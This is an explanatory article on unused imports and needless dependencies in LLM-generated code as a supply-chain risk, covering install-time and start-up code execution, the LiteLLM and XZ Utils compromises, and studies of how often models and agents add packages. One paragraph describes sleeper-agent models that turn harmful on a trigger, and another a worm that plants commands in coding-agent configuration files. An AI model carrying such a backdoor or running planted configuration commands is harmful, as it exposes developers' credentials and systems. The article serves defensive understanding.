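# Stray and unused code in LLM output as a security risk

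## What is stray code, and what does it bring into a program?

Stray code is anything in the output of a code-writing language model that the program does not need, such as an import nothing uses, a function nothing calls, or a package the project installs for no purpose. Programmers left stray code in their work long before models wrote code, and most of it only adds clutter. It is a security matter because some of it refers to outside software that strangers write and can change. Models also change how stray code gets into a program. Developers who type an import line have normally picked the package themselves, but when they accept a generated snippet, they also accept the model's choice of package versions, "often without realizing a choice was made at all", as Wang, Wu and colleagues observe in *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (2026).

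### Packages and the files that list them

Programmers rarely write all of a program's code themselves. They install packages, which are bundles of other people's code, from a registry. A registry is a public store where installation tools look up packages by name. Python's main registry is PyPI and JavaScript's is npm. Any Python developer can publish packages on PyPI as well as download them, according to the Python Packaging User Guide's *Glossary*. In *An Overview and Catalogue of Dependency Challenges in Open Source Software*, Mens and Decan (2024) count about 4.9 million packages on npm in October 2024, more than ten times as many as in April 2017.

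A package that a project installs is a dependency of that project. In Python, a command such as `pip install` copies the package onto the machine from a registry such as PyPI, and an import line in the source file later loads it into the running program. The install command and the import line can use different names for the same package. *Distribution package vs. import package*, in the Python Packaging User Guide, gives the example of the image library Pillow, which is installed as `Pillow` but imported as `PIL`. PyPI does not enforce any link between the two names, so someone who sees `import foo` and installs the PyPI package called "foo" may get an unrelated package, or a malicious one.

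Projects list the packages they want in a manifest, usually `requirements.txt` or `pyproject.toml` in Python and `package.json` in JavaScript. Many also keep a lockfile, which fixes the exact version of every package. According to npm's documentation page *package-lock.json*, npm rewrites its lockfile whenever it changes the manifest or the installed packages, so that teammates and servers install exactly the same dependencies.

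The lockfile is much longer than the manifest because it also lists transitive dependencies, the packages that other packages depend on and that the developer never requested by name. Mens and Decan summarise an earlier comparison of seven registries, which found that most packages with dependencies had few direct ones and many transitive ones. More than half of the top-level packages had a dependency tree at least three levels deep. An unneeded line in a manifest can therefore bring in many unneeded packages.

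### A script with one package too many

Suppose a developer asks a model for a short Python script that downloads a web page and prints it. The model returns this:

```python
import requests
import PACKAGE_X

page = requests.get(input("Address: "))
print(page.text)
```

With it comes a manifest of two lines:

```
requests==2.31.0
PACKAGE_X
```

The script uses `requests`, a genuine and popular package, to fetch the page. PACKAGE_X stands for any package the script doesn't need, and nothing after the import line mentions it. The script works once both packages are installed, so the developer has no particular reason to look again.

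The manifest pins `requests` to one version but gives no version for PACKAGE_X, so `pip` installs the newest one available. Models commonly do both. Wang and colleagues gave ten models 1,000 programming tasks from the question site Stack Overflow. When the prompt asked for a manifest, the models gave versions for between 6% and 59% of the libraries they used, depending on the model. When the prompt asked for a version beside each import, most models gave versions for far more libraries, and they tended to give the same version of a library. For `requests`, which has more than fifty published versions, 75% of the annotations were 2.31.0.

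### The kinds of stray code

`import PACKAGE_X` is an unused import. The matching manifest line also makes PACKAGE_X an unused dependency, a package that a project declares or installs but never calls. A project can have either one without the other. *Dependency Smells in JavaScript Projects* (2020) describes two ways unused dependencies end up in a manifest: developers delete the code that needed a package but forget to remove its manifest line, or they list a development tool among the packages the finished program needs. npm installs the package in both cases.

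A dead function is one that the program can never reach. *CWE-561*, an entry in the catalogue of software weaknesses that the American non-profit MITRE maintains, defines dead code as code "which can never be executed". The October 2026 edition adds that people use the term in several ways and that MITRE plans to work on the ambiguity. One of the entry's examples is a pair of functions that call each other but that nothing else calls. A search for functions without callers would miss both. Finding them takes a reachability analysis, which checks whether any path from the program's starting point leads to a given piece of code.

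MITRE also has a wider category, irrelevant code (*CWE-1164*), which is the closest official category to stray code. It covers code that is either unreachable or free of side effects, so that a developer could remove it without affecting what the program should do. PACKAGE_X might not qualify, because importing a Python package runs its `__init__.py` file, which can do whatever its author likes. The import may therefore have side effects even though the script has no use for it.

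Some stray references never appear in a manifest. A web page can load a JavaScript library from an address in a script tag, without installing anything. In *Investigating Security Implications of Automatically Generated Code on the Software Supply Chain*, Li and Gao (2025) looked for such references in model output, along with references to stylesheets, code repositories and the plugins that build systems download to assemble a program. If the model had also produced a results page for the script, with a script tag for a charting library that the page never uses, a check of `requirements.txt` would not reveal that reference.

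PACKAGE_X might also not exist. Models sometimes make up package names (package hallucination), and Li and Gao found that they also make up web domains, GitHub accounts and build plugins. An invented package is harder to recognise as a leftover than an unused import, because the generated code often includes a plausible example of how to use it. Installation fails until someone registers the name, which an attacker can do in a practice known as slopsquatting.

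Human developers were leaving unneeded code in programs before language models did. *Detecting and removing bloated dependencies in CommonJS packages* (2024) examined 91 JavaScript packages and found at least one bloated dependency, meaning one the package does not need, in 90 of them. Indirect dependencies made up 99.5% of these bloated dependencies. Direct ones, which developers had listed in a manifest, appeared in 46 of the packages, typically one to three in each. *Not All Dependencies are Equal* (2022) found that in 100 npm projects, 510 (59%) of the 863 dependencies that developers had declared as necessary for running the program were not in the finished product. Both samples are small, but they are enough to show that zero is the wrong baseline for judging a model, since human developers also leave a lot of unneeded code, most of it at levels of the dependency tree where they seldom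 look.

### Three places for one leftover

PACKAGE_X is an import in the source file, a line in the manifest, and a folder of code in the installed environment on the developer's disk. Deleting it from one of these places does not delete it from the others.

In *PyTrim*, Karakatsanis, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2025) describe how the developers of `softlayer-python` replaced `prettytable`, a package for printing tables, with a newer one in May 2022. The developers removed every use of `prettytable` from the source code but left its name in four configuration files. Common tools do only part of this cleanup. A source-code checker such as `autoflake` can delete unused import lines, but it doesn't edit the manifest. Tools such as `deptry` compare the packages listed in the manifest with the imports and report those that look unused, but the developer has to remove them. If the project has a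 lockfile, that must be corrected too. PyTrim edits both source files and manifests, but it only warns that the lockfile may be out of date, because Karakatsanis and colleagues judged it unsafe to regenerate the file automatically.

Editing a manifest doesn't uninstall anything in Python either, because `pip` installs the packages the file lists and leaves any others in place. For the web-page script, the partial clean-ups have these results.

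| What the developer deletes | What remains | What happens next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The import line | Manifest line, installed copy | The next fresh installation fetches PACKAGE_X again |
| The manifest line | Import line, installed copy | The script still works here, and fails on a new machine |
| The installed copy | Import line, manifest line | The script stops at the import until someone reinstalls PACKAGE_X |

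The failures in the last two rows can lead to a bad fix. A developer in a hurry who sees an error message about a missing package may install it. A coding agent, a model that edits files and runs commands as well as suggesting code, may do the same.

### Three ways a package can be dangerous

PACKAGE_X may be a genuine package whose developers accidentally introduced a flaw that now has a CVE number, an identifier in the public list of security flaws. Wang and colleagues found that models routinely choose versions with known flaws. When models gave a version beside each import, between 37% and 56% of the tasks, depending on the model, included at least one such version. `requests` 2.31.0 was among the most common. For each model, at least 72% of the flaws were public before the model's training data ended. These figures count flawed versions, but a flawed version harms a program only if an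 attacker can reach the flaw through that program, which is often impossible when the program never calls the package.

PACKAGE_X may also be malicious from the start. Ladisa, Plate and colleagues distinguish two routes in *Taxonomy of Attacks on Open-Source Software Supply Chains* (2022). An attacker can create a new package and advertise it, or publish one under a name that people will confuse with a trusted one, such as `dajngo` for `django`. The second route takes little effort, because the attacker needs no access to the project whose name they imitate. *Backstabber's Knife Collection* (2020) gathered 174 malicious packages from real attacks between 2015 and 2019, and 61% of them relied on look-alike names.

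Finally, PACKAGE_X could be a good package today that an attacker takes over next year. Mens and Decan recount two such cases. In 2018, the maintainer of the npm package `event-stream` unknowingly handed it to a malicious developer, who added code to steal cryptocurrency. In the other case, which made news in March 2024, an attacker put a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool for Linux, after spending two years winning the trust of a maintainer who could no longer keep up with the work. Someone who checked either package when adopting it, before the takeover, would have found nothing wrong.

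Pinning a version reduces one of these dangers but can prolong the other. Pinning `requests` to 2.31.0 keeps an old flaw in place, while leaving PACKAGE_X without a version means that a fresh installation will use a hijacked release as soon as it is the newest. The dangers also differ in how much they depend on the script. A flaw in code written in good faith generally does harm only if something calls that code, but an attacker who writes the code can make it run without the script calling it, for instance during installation.

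A dormant payload is harmful code in a program or package that does nothing until some later event. Ladisa and colleagues list conditions that attackers can attach to a payload, including the operating system and the stage of the software's life, so it might stay inactive during testing and run in use. *Backstabber's Knife Collection* describes a payload that performed a lookup and skipped the attack if the result was empty or the unusable address 0.0.0.0.

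A sleeper agent is a language model that behaves normally until a trigger appears in its input, and harmfully after that. Because the harmful behaviour is in the model itself, the model can write new bad code after someone has deleted the old. A dormant payload, by contrast, is in the files, where a scanner might find it, and deleting the files removes it. Stray code doesn't require a sleeper agent. Li and Gao assumed ordinary models, without backdoors or poisoned training data, and still found hijackable references in the output of all four they tested.

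### If nothing calls it, why care?

There is a reasonable case for not worrying about stray code. MITRE lists only reduced reliability and performance as consequences of irrelevant code. For dead code, it adds that an attacker who has already exploited another weakness, such as a buffer overflow, may be able to steer the program into code it would otherwise never reach. On this view, leftover code can make an existing attack worse but doesn't give the attacker initial access.

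*CVE-2025-34205*, a September 2025 entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, describes a leftover script, `resetroot.php`, in older versions of a printing product from Vasion. The script required no login, and running it set the database administrator's name to "root" and the password to "password". Anyone who could reach it over the network could take control of the database without breaking in first. The vendor called the problem "Dead / Insecure PHP Code", but the script was dead only in the sense that the product had no use for it. It was not dead by MITRE's definition, because a web server will run such a file for anyone who requests it.

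Saying that nothing calls a piece of code can therefore mean that the program doesn't call it or that nothing can, and only the second is reassuring. PACKAGE_X has no web address for an outsider to request, so whether it is a risk when the script doesn't use it depends on what else on the machine can run it.

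## When does a dependency run if nothing uses it?

PACKAGE_X's code can run when a tool installs it, when the Python interpreter starts, when a program imports it, or when a program calls one of its functions. Only the last requires a program to use the package. An update can also replace harmless code with harmful code.

### During installation

npm lets a package's author list commands in `package.json` under names such as `preinstall` and `postinstall`. npm runs these install scripts with the permissions of whoever typed `npm install`. Genuine packages use them to compile a component or to fetch a program that suits the user's operating system. Attackers use them because they need nothing further from the victim: of the malicious packages in *Backstabber's Knife Collection*, 56% started their attack on installation. Developers can turn install scripts off, and some package managers do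 so by default. Where the scripts do run, it makes no difference whether the project ever imports the package.

Python packages are distributed as wheels or source distributions. A wheel is already built, so `pip` unpacks it without running any of the package's code. A source distribution has to be built first, so `pip` runs the package's `setup.py` or the build tool that the package specifies. `pip` prefers a suitable wheel, but the package's author decides whether to publish one. If PACKAGE_X is on PyPI only as a source distribution, its author's code runs on the developer's machine before the web-page script is ever run. Even `pip download` can trigger this code, since `pip` may need to start the build to find the package's dependencies.

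### When Python starts

`pip` puts packages in a folder called `site-packages`. Whenever the Python interpreter starts, it looks there for files ending in `.pth`, whose main purpose is to add directories to Python's module search path. Python also executes any line in these files that begins with `import`. *PEP 829* (Warsaw, 2026), a proposal to replace this mechanism, points out that semicolons can join further statements to the import, so a whole program can fit on one line.

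Python's *site* documentation warns that these lines always run at start-up, "regardless of whether a particular module is actually going to be used". The only exception is starting Python with the `-S` option, which turns the mechanism off. The behaviour is publicly known, since Python's *bpo-33944* added a similar warning to the documentation in 2019.

If PACKAGE_X installs a `.pth` file, any Python program in the same environment, including a test runner, a code formatter or `pip`, will run the package's code. Deleting `import PACKAGE_X` from the script does not prevent this.

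Python is phasing out executable lines in `.pth` files over three years. Packages will instead use `.start` files, which list functions to run. These functions also run at every start-up, whether or not a program uses the package. When Python's Steering Council accepted *PEP 829*, which proposed the change, it asked for the text to acknowledge that this closes one specific route and does not materially change the broader threat.

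### On import, on call and after an update

The import line in the web-page script runs PACKAGE_X's `__init__.py`. If the developer deletes that line but leaves PACKAGE_X in the manifest, the code doesn't run unless another package imports it.

In May 2026, attackers published a malicious version of `mistralai`, the Python package for Mistral's AI models. Its payload ran when the package was imported. LiteLLM, which also connects to Mistral's models, told its users they didn't need to do anything, because its code neither installs nor imports `mistralai`. Even someone who had installed the malicious version would have been safe from that payload as long as nothing imported it.

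Code inside a function waits for a call. Most accidental flaws are in such code.

An update to a dependency changes the code that can run. A range such as `PACKAGE_X>=1.0` has no upper limit, so it allows new releases, just as leaving out the version number does.

| Moment | Mechanism | Installed, never imported | Imported, never called |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Installation | npm install scripts; building a Python source distribution | Runs | Runs |
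| Interpreter start-up | Python `.pth` and `.start` files | Runs | Runs |
| Import | Top-level code of the imported module | Does not run | Runs |
| Call | Code inside a function | Does not run | Does not run, unless other code in the package calls it |
| Later update | A loose version range lets in a new release | New code can run at installation or start-up | New code can also run at import |

### How Go differs

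Go closes most of these routes. Its compiler rejects a source file that imports a package without using it, so a Go version of the web-page script would not compile until someone removed PACKAGE_X. Go also has no install scripts. *How Go Mitigates Supply Chain Attacks* (Valsorda, 2022) lists as an explicit design goal that neither downloading nor building a package should let its code execute. Packages that the program doesn't import are left out of the finished program, and a build doesn't use a new release until someone asks for it.

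A programmer can get around the first rule by writing an underscore before the package's name in the import line. The compiler then accepts the import, and the package's initialisation code runs whenever the program starts. Because somebody has to write the underscore, the leftover is easier to spot than an ordinary unused import in Python.

### LiteLLM, March 2026

LiteLLM is a Python library that gives programs one interface to more than a hundred language model providers. Many AI tools depend on it, and PyPI counts 15 to 20 million installations a week. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of it, thirteen minutes apart. Both stole passwords and keys, but they had different triggers.

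Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* lists the first upload, version 1.82.7, at 10:39 UTC. According to StepSecurity, a company that monitors build systems and analyzed both versions, the attackers had hidden the payload in `proxy_server.py`, the file for LiteLLM's optional server. The payload ran when someone started that server or imported that module, so installing 1.82.7 without doing either did not trigger it.

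Version 1.82.8 followed at 10:52. It kept the payload in `proxy_server.py` and added a file, `litellm_init.pth`. Coopersmith (2026) passed the public issue report on to a security mailing list the same day, in *litellm pypi packages compromised, infostealer added*. The report described a script that ran "every time the Python interpreter starts", even if nothing imported LiteLLM.

PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes the malware as running on install, which isn't quite right for either version. StepSecurity found that installing 1.82.8 only put the `.pth` file in place, and that the payload ran the next time Python started. The delay could be very short, but it matters for detection because a scanner that looks for suspicious install scripts would have found none. Checking the files against the package's own list of contents would not have helped either, because the attackers had added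 `litellm_init.pth` to the list with a valid checksum.

The payload collected SSH keys, cloud credentials, database passwords, shell histories and cryptocurrency wallets, encrypted them, and sent them to `models.litellm.cloud`, an address unrelated to the real project. It also installed a second program that checked another server for new instructions about every 50 minutes. On machines with access to a Kubernetes cluster (a group of servers that run software together), the payload tried to install that program on every server in the cluster. Uninstalling LiteLLM would have left the second program running.

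An engineer at FutureSearch, a company that builds AI research tools, found the attack because of a mistake in the malware. The line in `litellm_init.pth` started a new Python process, which read the same `.pth` file and started another, and so on until the machine froze. In FutureSearch's *How a Poisoned litellm Package Compromised an MCP Server in Cursor*, the engineer recalls about 11,000 running processes.

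The engineer's code editor, Cursor, tried to load an MCP server, a small program that gives a language model access to outside tools. The company had mostly stopped using this server. The launcher `uvx` downloaded the server's dependencies, which included LiteLLM with no fixed version, so it fetched a release that was only minutes old. The engineer had not chosen to install LiteLLM that day, no model had recommended it, and nobody had tricked a model.

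FutureSearch opened the public issue at 11:48. About an hour later, bots flooded it with comments such as "Worked like a charm", and someone used a maintainer's compromised account to close it. PyPI then quarantined the package, which stopped further installations.

Accounts of the exposure differ. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives about 40 minutes, and FutureSearch's follow-up analysis counted 47,000 downloads in 46 minutes. PyPI reports 2 hours and 32 minutes and more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI's figures are more believable because it runs the registry and carried out the quarantine. A 40-minute window from the first upload would also have ended before FutureSearch opened its issue.

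PyPI used the download count to estimate how many users had left the version open. LiteLLM normally gets about 1,700 installations a minute. The malicious versions got roughly 780 a minute, so PyPI concluded that between 40% and 50% of installations took the latest release. This figure is rough because it assumes normal traffic during those hours, and downloads may outnumber victims because build servers may install the same package many times a day. It still suggests that developers commonly leave out the version number, as happened with PACKAGE_X.

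Other projects passed the risk on to their users. StepSecurity lists several that required a minimum version of LiteLLM but set no maximum. One was `browser-use`, a tool that lets models operate a web browser, and its installer fetched version 1.82.8. LiteLLM's official Docker image, a packaged copy of its server, was not affected because it specified exact versions of its dependencies.

It is less clear how the attackers got in. LiteLLM's maintainers and PyPI trace the theft of publishing credentials to Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM ran in its build system and that attackers had compromised earlier that month. BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* casts doubt on this, because the build logs it sampled from 19 to 24 March show LiteLLM's system installing a clean version of Trivy each time.

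### A small change that activates a dormant file

An attacker can split a payload by putting most of it in a file that nothing runs, then later adding a line elsewhere that runs it. Neither part looks very suspicious on its own.

The 2024 backdoor in XZ Utils worked this way. The attacker, by then a trusted maintainer, added two compressed files to the test data folder. The name of one marked it as deliberately corrupt, which gave reviewers a reason not to expect sensible contents. Andres Freund, the Microsoft engineer who discovered the backdoor, noted in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024) that the tests in version 5.6.0 did not use either file.

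An altered build script, `build-to-host.m4`, activated the hidden code. The alteration was in the archives that Linux distributions download to compile XZ, but not in the public code repository. When a distribution built the software, the script extracted the hidden code from the test files and changed the build instructions so that the compiler included a malicious component in `liblzma`, XZ's compression library. It did this only on 64-bit Intel-type Linux systems, and only during the build of a Debian or RPM package, the two main formats for Linux software. A developer who compiled the code from the repository would have got a clean library.

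The target was `sshd`, the program that handles remote logins on most Linux servers, and `sshd` does not use `liblzma`. Debian and several other distributions had modified `sshd` to report its status to the system manager, systemd. That modification loaded a systemd library, which loaded `liblzma`. The malicious code ran while the system was loading the library, before `sshd` had called any compression function, and it altered how `sshd` checked login keys. Freund noticed because logins had slowed from about 0.3 seconds to 0.8.

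A second compromise of LiteLLM, in October 2026, also relied on a small change to the build. Jensen and Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, explain that the company had accidentally published a master key in May and never revoked it. The attacker used the key to take control of the project's GitHub repositories and redirected the release system to a malicious copy of the code. LiteLLM's own pipeline then built and signed version 1.107.0.

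Singh (2026), in *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*, found one suspicious line in the published source archive:

```
data = "cook"
```

This build setting copied a folder called `cook` into the wheel, and `pip` unpacked its contents into `site-packages`. The folder held a credential stealer, a 12-byte `.pth` file that imported it with the line `import cook`, and a separate backdoor. The stealer and the backdoor both ran at every start-up. The attacker had left the folder out of the source archive, so anyone reading the archive would have seen the setting but not the payload. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reports about 49,000 downloads in roughly two hours.

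Sometimes the small change is in a configuration file that developers don't think of as code. SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code* describes Miasma, a worm that spread through code repositories in June 2026. In one project the attacker added six files under the title "chore: update dependencies". One was a 4.3-megabyte script that led to a credential stealer, and the other five were there to launch it. Across the campaign, SafeDep found the same command, `node .github/setup.js`, in seven kinds of configuration file, used by the coding agents Claude Code and Gemini CLI, the editors Cursor and VS Code, and the package managers npm, Composer and Bundler.

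Some of these files run their command when a developer installs dependencies or runs the tests. Others run it when someone opens the project's folder or starts an agent session, usually after one prompt asking whether to trust the folder. The project doesn't have to import the script, and no manifest lists it as a dependency. An unexplained configuration file in generated code therefore deserves at least as much attention as an unexplained import.

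### Is unreachable code harmless?

Many security teams would still give PACKAGE_X a low priority. If no path in the program leads to a flawed function, no input will trigger the flaw, and working on it takes time away from flaws that matter. The research largely supports this view.

Mir, Keshani and Proksch studied packages in Maven, the main registry for Java, in *On the Effect of Transitivity and Granularity on Vulnerability Propagation in the Maven Ecosystem* (2023). About a third of the packages had a known flaw somewhere among their direct and transitive dependencies. When the researchers traced which functions called which, fewer than 1% had a path to the flawed code.

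Smaller studies found narrower gaps. In *Towards Smoother Library Migrations* (2018), Zapata, Kula and colleagues inspected 60 JavaScript projects by hand, each connected to one of three severe flaws. Up to 73.3% of the projects that still had an outdated version were safe in practice. In *Vulnerable Open Source Dependencies* (2018), Pashchenko, Plate and colleagues examined 200 Java libraries and found that about 20% of the dependencies with known flaws were never deployed.

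The studies count different things, so their percentages aren't comparable, and automated analysis can miss paths that a program creates only while running. Still, all the studies indicate that a list of flawed packages greatly overstates the number of flaws an attacker can use. If PACKAGE_X is a genuine package and the script never calls it, a known flaw in one of its functions is probably harmless in that script.

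The argument holds only if the program determines what runs, but with a malicious package the attacker chooses. A reachability analysis of the web-page script starts at the script's first line, and an install script or a `.pth` file has already run by then. In a project with LiteLLM 1.82.8 installed, the same analysis would have found no path to `litellm_init.pth`, because Python itself ran that file. A team that used reachability to filter all its warnings could have dismissed the one about LiteLLM as unreachable.

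A finding that a package is "unreachable" also applies only to the version analysed. LiteLLM was still a genuine package at 10:38 on 24 March, and its bugs posed little risk to a project that never called it. Reachability is a sensible way to decide which accidental flaws to fix first, but it doesn't justify keeping a package the program doesn't need.

Code in a genuine package can sometimes run even if the program never uses the package. Programs often turn objects into bytes to store or send them, and later rebuild the objects from those bytes, which is called deserialization. Java's built-in deserialization reads class names from the incoming data, finds those classes among all the libraries available to the program, and runs some of their code as it rebuilds the objects. An attacker who can supply the data can therefore choose classes that the program's own code never mentions.

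Security researchers demonstrated the danger in 2015 with Commons Collections, a widely used Java library of data structures. They found classes in it that an attacker could chain together to run any command. An application was vulnerable if it deserialized untrusted data and had the library available, even if it never called the library.

Sayar, Bartel and colleagues (2023) tested 19 public exploits of this type against many library versions in *An In-depth Study of Java Deserialization Remote-Code Execution Exploits and Vulnerabilities*. A change as minor as making a class public could make it useful to an attacker, and 37.5% of the libraries they studied had never received a fix. Each unused library in a Java program that deserializes untrusted data may therefore give an attacker more code to use. Removing PACKAGE_X would do little to protect the web-page script from this kind of attack,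 because Python's own deserialization module, `pickle`, already lets hostile data call functions in the standard library without the extra package.

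## How often do models leave unused code and add packages nobody needs?

Models often leave unused imports and variables in the code they write. It is much less clear how often they add unnecessary packages, because most studies count packages without checking whether the program needed them. The studies also use different units, such as lines, snippets, pull requests and packages, so their percentages are seldom directly comparable.

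### Dead code per line and per task

*Assessing the Quality and Security of AI-Generated Code* (Sabra, Schmitt and Tyler, 2025) tested five models on 4,442 Java programming tasks. The researchers work for Sonar, which sells the code checker SonarQube, and they checked every answer with about 550 SonarQube rules. Roughly nine in ten findings were code smells, patterns that make code harder to maintain but are not themselves errors. Dead, unused or redundant code made up 14.8% of the code smells from Claude Sonnet 4 and 42.7% of those from OpenCoder-8B, a small open model.

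These shares are a poor guide to how much dead code a model writes, because each is a fraction of that model's code smells and falls when the model produces more smells of other kinds. Multiplying the share by the number of code smells per thousand lines gives a fairer figure. The same data also give a rate per task.

| Model | Share of code smells | Findings per 1,000 lines | Findings per 100 tasks |
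| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14.8% | 2.7 | 22 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 17.4% | 3.7 | 24 |
| GPT-4o | 26.3% | 6.2 | 29 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 34.8% | 8.2 | 36 |
| OpenCoder-8B | 42.7% | 12.8 | 35 |

OpenCoder-8B left almost five times as much dead code per line as Claude Sonnet 4, but only about one and a half times as much per task, because Claude Sonnet 4 wrote three times as many lines for the same tasks. The rate per task matters more to a developer who accepts whole answers.

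Much of this dead code is harmless. SonarQube reported 661 empty classes or methods in OpenCoder-8B's answers, about 43% of its findings in this category, and these contain no code to run. The category's description doesn't mention unused imports.

The study has no human-written solutions for comparison. *Code That Works, Environments That Don't* (Vangala and Malik, 2026) cites earlier research in which 14.8% of compiled Java methods were unreachable. This matches Claude Sonnet 4's figure only by coincidence, since Claude's figure is a share of code smells rather than methods.

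Short functions seem to contain less unnecessary code. For *Unveiling Inefficiencies in LLM-Generated Code* (2025), two researchers hand-labelled 492 Python answers from three small open models. They found steps that contributed nothing to the result in 2.4% of the answers and needlessly repeated steps in 5.3%. Their categories included missing imports, which affected 3.7% of the answers, but not unused imports.

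### Unused imports in conversations and projects

*Developer-LLM Conversations* (Zhong, Zou and Adams, 2025) covers 587,568 conversations in which people got code from ChatGPT models between April 2023 and July 2025. The researchers ran standard code checkers on the snippets in the first answers. The checkers reported unused imports in 9.4% of the Python snippets and unused variables in 3.7%. They also reported unused variables in 33.7% of JavaScript snippets, uncalled functions in 17.8% of C++ snippets and unnecessary imports in 5.3% of Java snippets.

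Some of these are probably false alarms. People often ask for a fragment to paste into a larger program, and that program may call functions that the fragment defines but never uses. The JavaScript checker also reported undefined variables in 75.3% of snippets, which suggests that many relied on names defined elsewhere.

The 9.4% also includes imports that bring in no outside code. An unused `import os` counts the same as an unused `import PACKAGE_X`, although `os` comes with Python. Latendresse, Khatoonabadi and Shihab (2025) separated the two kinds in *How Robust are LLM-Generated Library Imports?*. They put 112 Python questions from Stack Overflow to six models from 2024, and the answers imported 87 different libraries. Of these, 54% were outside packages and 41% were Python's own modules. But they counted each library once, however often it appeared, and didn't check whether the code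 used it, so their figures can't be combined with the 9.4% to estimate how often models import an outside package without using it.

The 9.4% also has no usable human baseline. Zhong and colleagues cite a study of human-written Jupyter notebooks, documents that combine code with its results, in which unused imports made up 24.1% of the checker's warnings. Nobody can convert that figure into a share of notebooks or snippets without knowing how many warnings each notebook had.

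Unused imports also get into established projects. Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, studied about 302,600 commits (saved sets of changes) from 6,299 GitHub projects, where the project's records named an AI assistant as author or co-author of each commit. They ran code checkers on the files before and after each commit to count only the problems it introduced. The sample is one of the more current ones. It runs to early 2026, and nearly half of the commits were less than three months old when the researchers analysed them.

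The commits introduced 17,376 unused imports and 24,357 unused function arguments in Python, and 28,272 unused variables or parameters in JavaScript and TypeScript. The unused imports averaged one for every 17 commits. The rate among commits that changed Python must be higher, because many of the commits changed no Python. The problems were also unevenly distributed, with only 9.1% of the commits introducing any that were detectable by the checkers.

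Liu and colleagues found that 22.7% of the problems they tracked were still in the latest version of the project. The assistants removed 439,817 code smells and added 432,748. The survival rate and the smell counts each combine many kinds of problem, so we can't tell from them whether unused imports last longer than other problems or whether assistants remove as many unused imports as they add. The study has no human commits for comparison.

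### How often agents add packages

Adding a line to a project's manifest usually brings in new outside code, while an unused import of a package the project already installs does not. In *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Twist and Zhang (2026) examined library imports and new dependencies in 26,760 pull requests (proposed changes to a project) from five coding agents. The agents imported at least one library in 29.5% of the pull requests but added a new dependency in only 1.3%. Most of the imports were probably of standard modules or packages the project already had.

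Those 1.3% amount to 345 pull requests, which added 2,128 dependencies, an average of about six each. A few of the pull requests created entire new projects. Testing and development tools were common additions.

Singla, Çakar and colleagues (2026) report what looks like a far higher figure in *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making*. Additions made up 45% of agents' dependency changes in their study of 33,596 pull requests by agents and 6,618 by humans. They did the study to prepare for DepDec-Bench, their proposed test of how well agents choose dependencies.

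The 1.3% and 45% figures are consistent because Twist and Zhang divide by all pull requests, while Singla and colleagues divide by the 53,277 changes agents made to manifests. Agents can leave manifests unchanged in most pull requests and still add packages in nearly half of the manifest changes they make.

The numbers of additions are harder to reconcile. Both teams used the same collection of pull requests, AIDev-Pop, but Singla and colleagues' figures give about 24,000 additions (45% of 53,277), eleven times as many as Twist and Zhang found. Singla and colleagues covered more programming languages and 6,836 more pull requests. For that to explain the whole difference, the extra pull requests would have to average more than three additions each.

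Differences in how the teams read the manifests probably matter too. Both searched for dependencies with text patterns, and Twist and Zhang acknowledge that their patterns may miss some cases. Their count for JavaScript and TypeScript looks low, with additions in nine of 7,480 pull requests. Agents added an average of 0.08 or 0.7 dependencies per pull request, depending on which team is right.

Based on Singla and colleagues' other figures, additions made up about 47% of the humans' dependency changes, so the 45% doesn't show that agents are especially inclined to add packages.

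The same study found that when agents added or updated a package, they chose a version with a publicly known flaw 2.46% of the time, against 1.64% for humans. A fixed version was already available for 87% of the agents' flawed choices. Fixing the agents' choices required a move to a new major version, which can break the program, 36.8% of the time, against 12.9% for humans. Overall, the agents introduced 924 flawed versions and fixed 826, while the humans introduced 659 and fixed 1,975. The researchers don't know whether agents and humans were doing similar work, so some of the difference may come from the tasks.

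Both percentages are far below Wang and colleagues' 37% to 56%, but that range is a share of tasks, not of packages.

There is some newer evidence that agents choose old package versions. *YUL* (2026) presents a tool that blocks outdated dependencies. Without it, a coding agent declared an outdated dependency in 29% of runs with an Opus model and 39% with a DeepSeek model. An outdated version isn't necessarily flawed, though, and these figures don't show whether the program needed the package.

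### Did the program need the package?

Singla and colleagues couldn't tell whether the packages agents added were necessary, because AIDev-Pop doesn't record whether a project already had something that did the same job or whether a few lines of ordinary code would have been enough. They plan to test this in DepDec-Bench. In one proposed task, an agent must use a package the project already has to repair a program that reads dates, and the agent fails if it adds another package.

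Vangala and Malik come closest to answering this question, though for small laboratory tasks. They gave three agents (Claude Code, Codex and Gemini Code Assist) 50 tasks in each of four languages, such as encrypting a file or summarising a spreadsheet. For each task, the agent wrote a program and its manifest. They then installed the packages in a clean environment, ran the program and recorded which files it opened. They counted a package as unused if the agent listed it in the first manifest but the finished program never opened the package's files.

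By this measure, about 5% of the listed packages were unused in Python and Java, and about 49% in JavaScript. The C++ results are unreliable because many C++ libraries are compiled into the program, leaving no separate file to open. In all the languages, a package that loads only under certain options counts as unused if the test run didn't use those options.

The JavaScript average combines very different results. On a slightly different calculation, about 7% of the packages that Claude Code listed were unused, compared with 79% for Codex and 96% for Gemini. Gemini's figure seems doubtful. The published averages imply that at least four-fifths of its JavaScript programs loaded some packages but hardly any of the ones it had listed, even though a JavaScript program normally loads an indirect package through the direct one that requires it. The researchers may have matched some files to the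 wrong package names, or the programs may have loaded packages that Gemini had listed as development tools, which the researchers didn't count.

Even if the 49% is right, it doesn't show that agents are worse than people. *Not All Dependencies are Equal* reported 59% for human projects. However, the two figures use different tests of whether a dependency is used, and the human projects had had time to accumulate leftover dependencies, while the agents started from nothing.

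Sources disagree about the human figure for Java. *Stdlib or Third-Party?* (2026) cites a study of Maven packages as finding that 75% of dependencies were bloated. Vangala and Malik describe the same result as 75% of packages having at least one bloated dependency, a much weaker claim. Until that is settled, the figure is a poor baseline for the agents' 5%.

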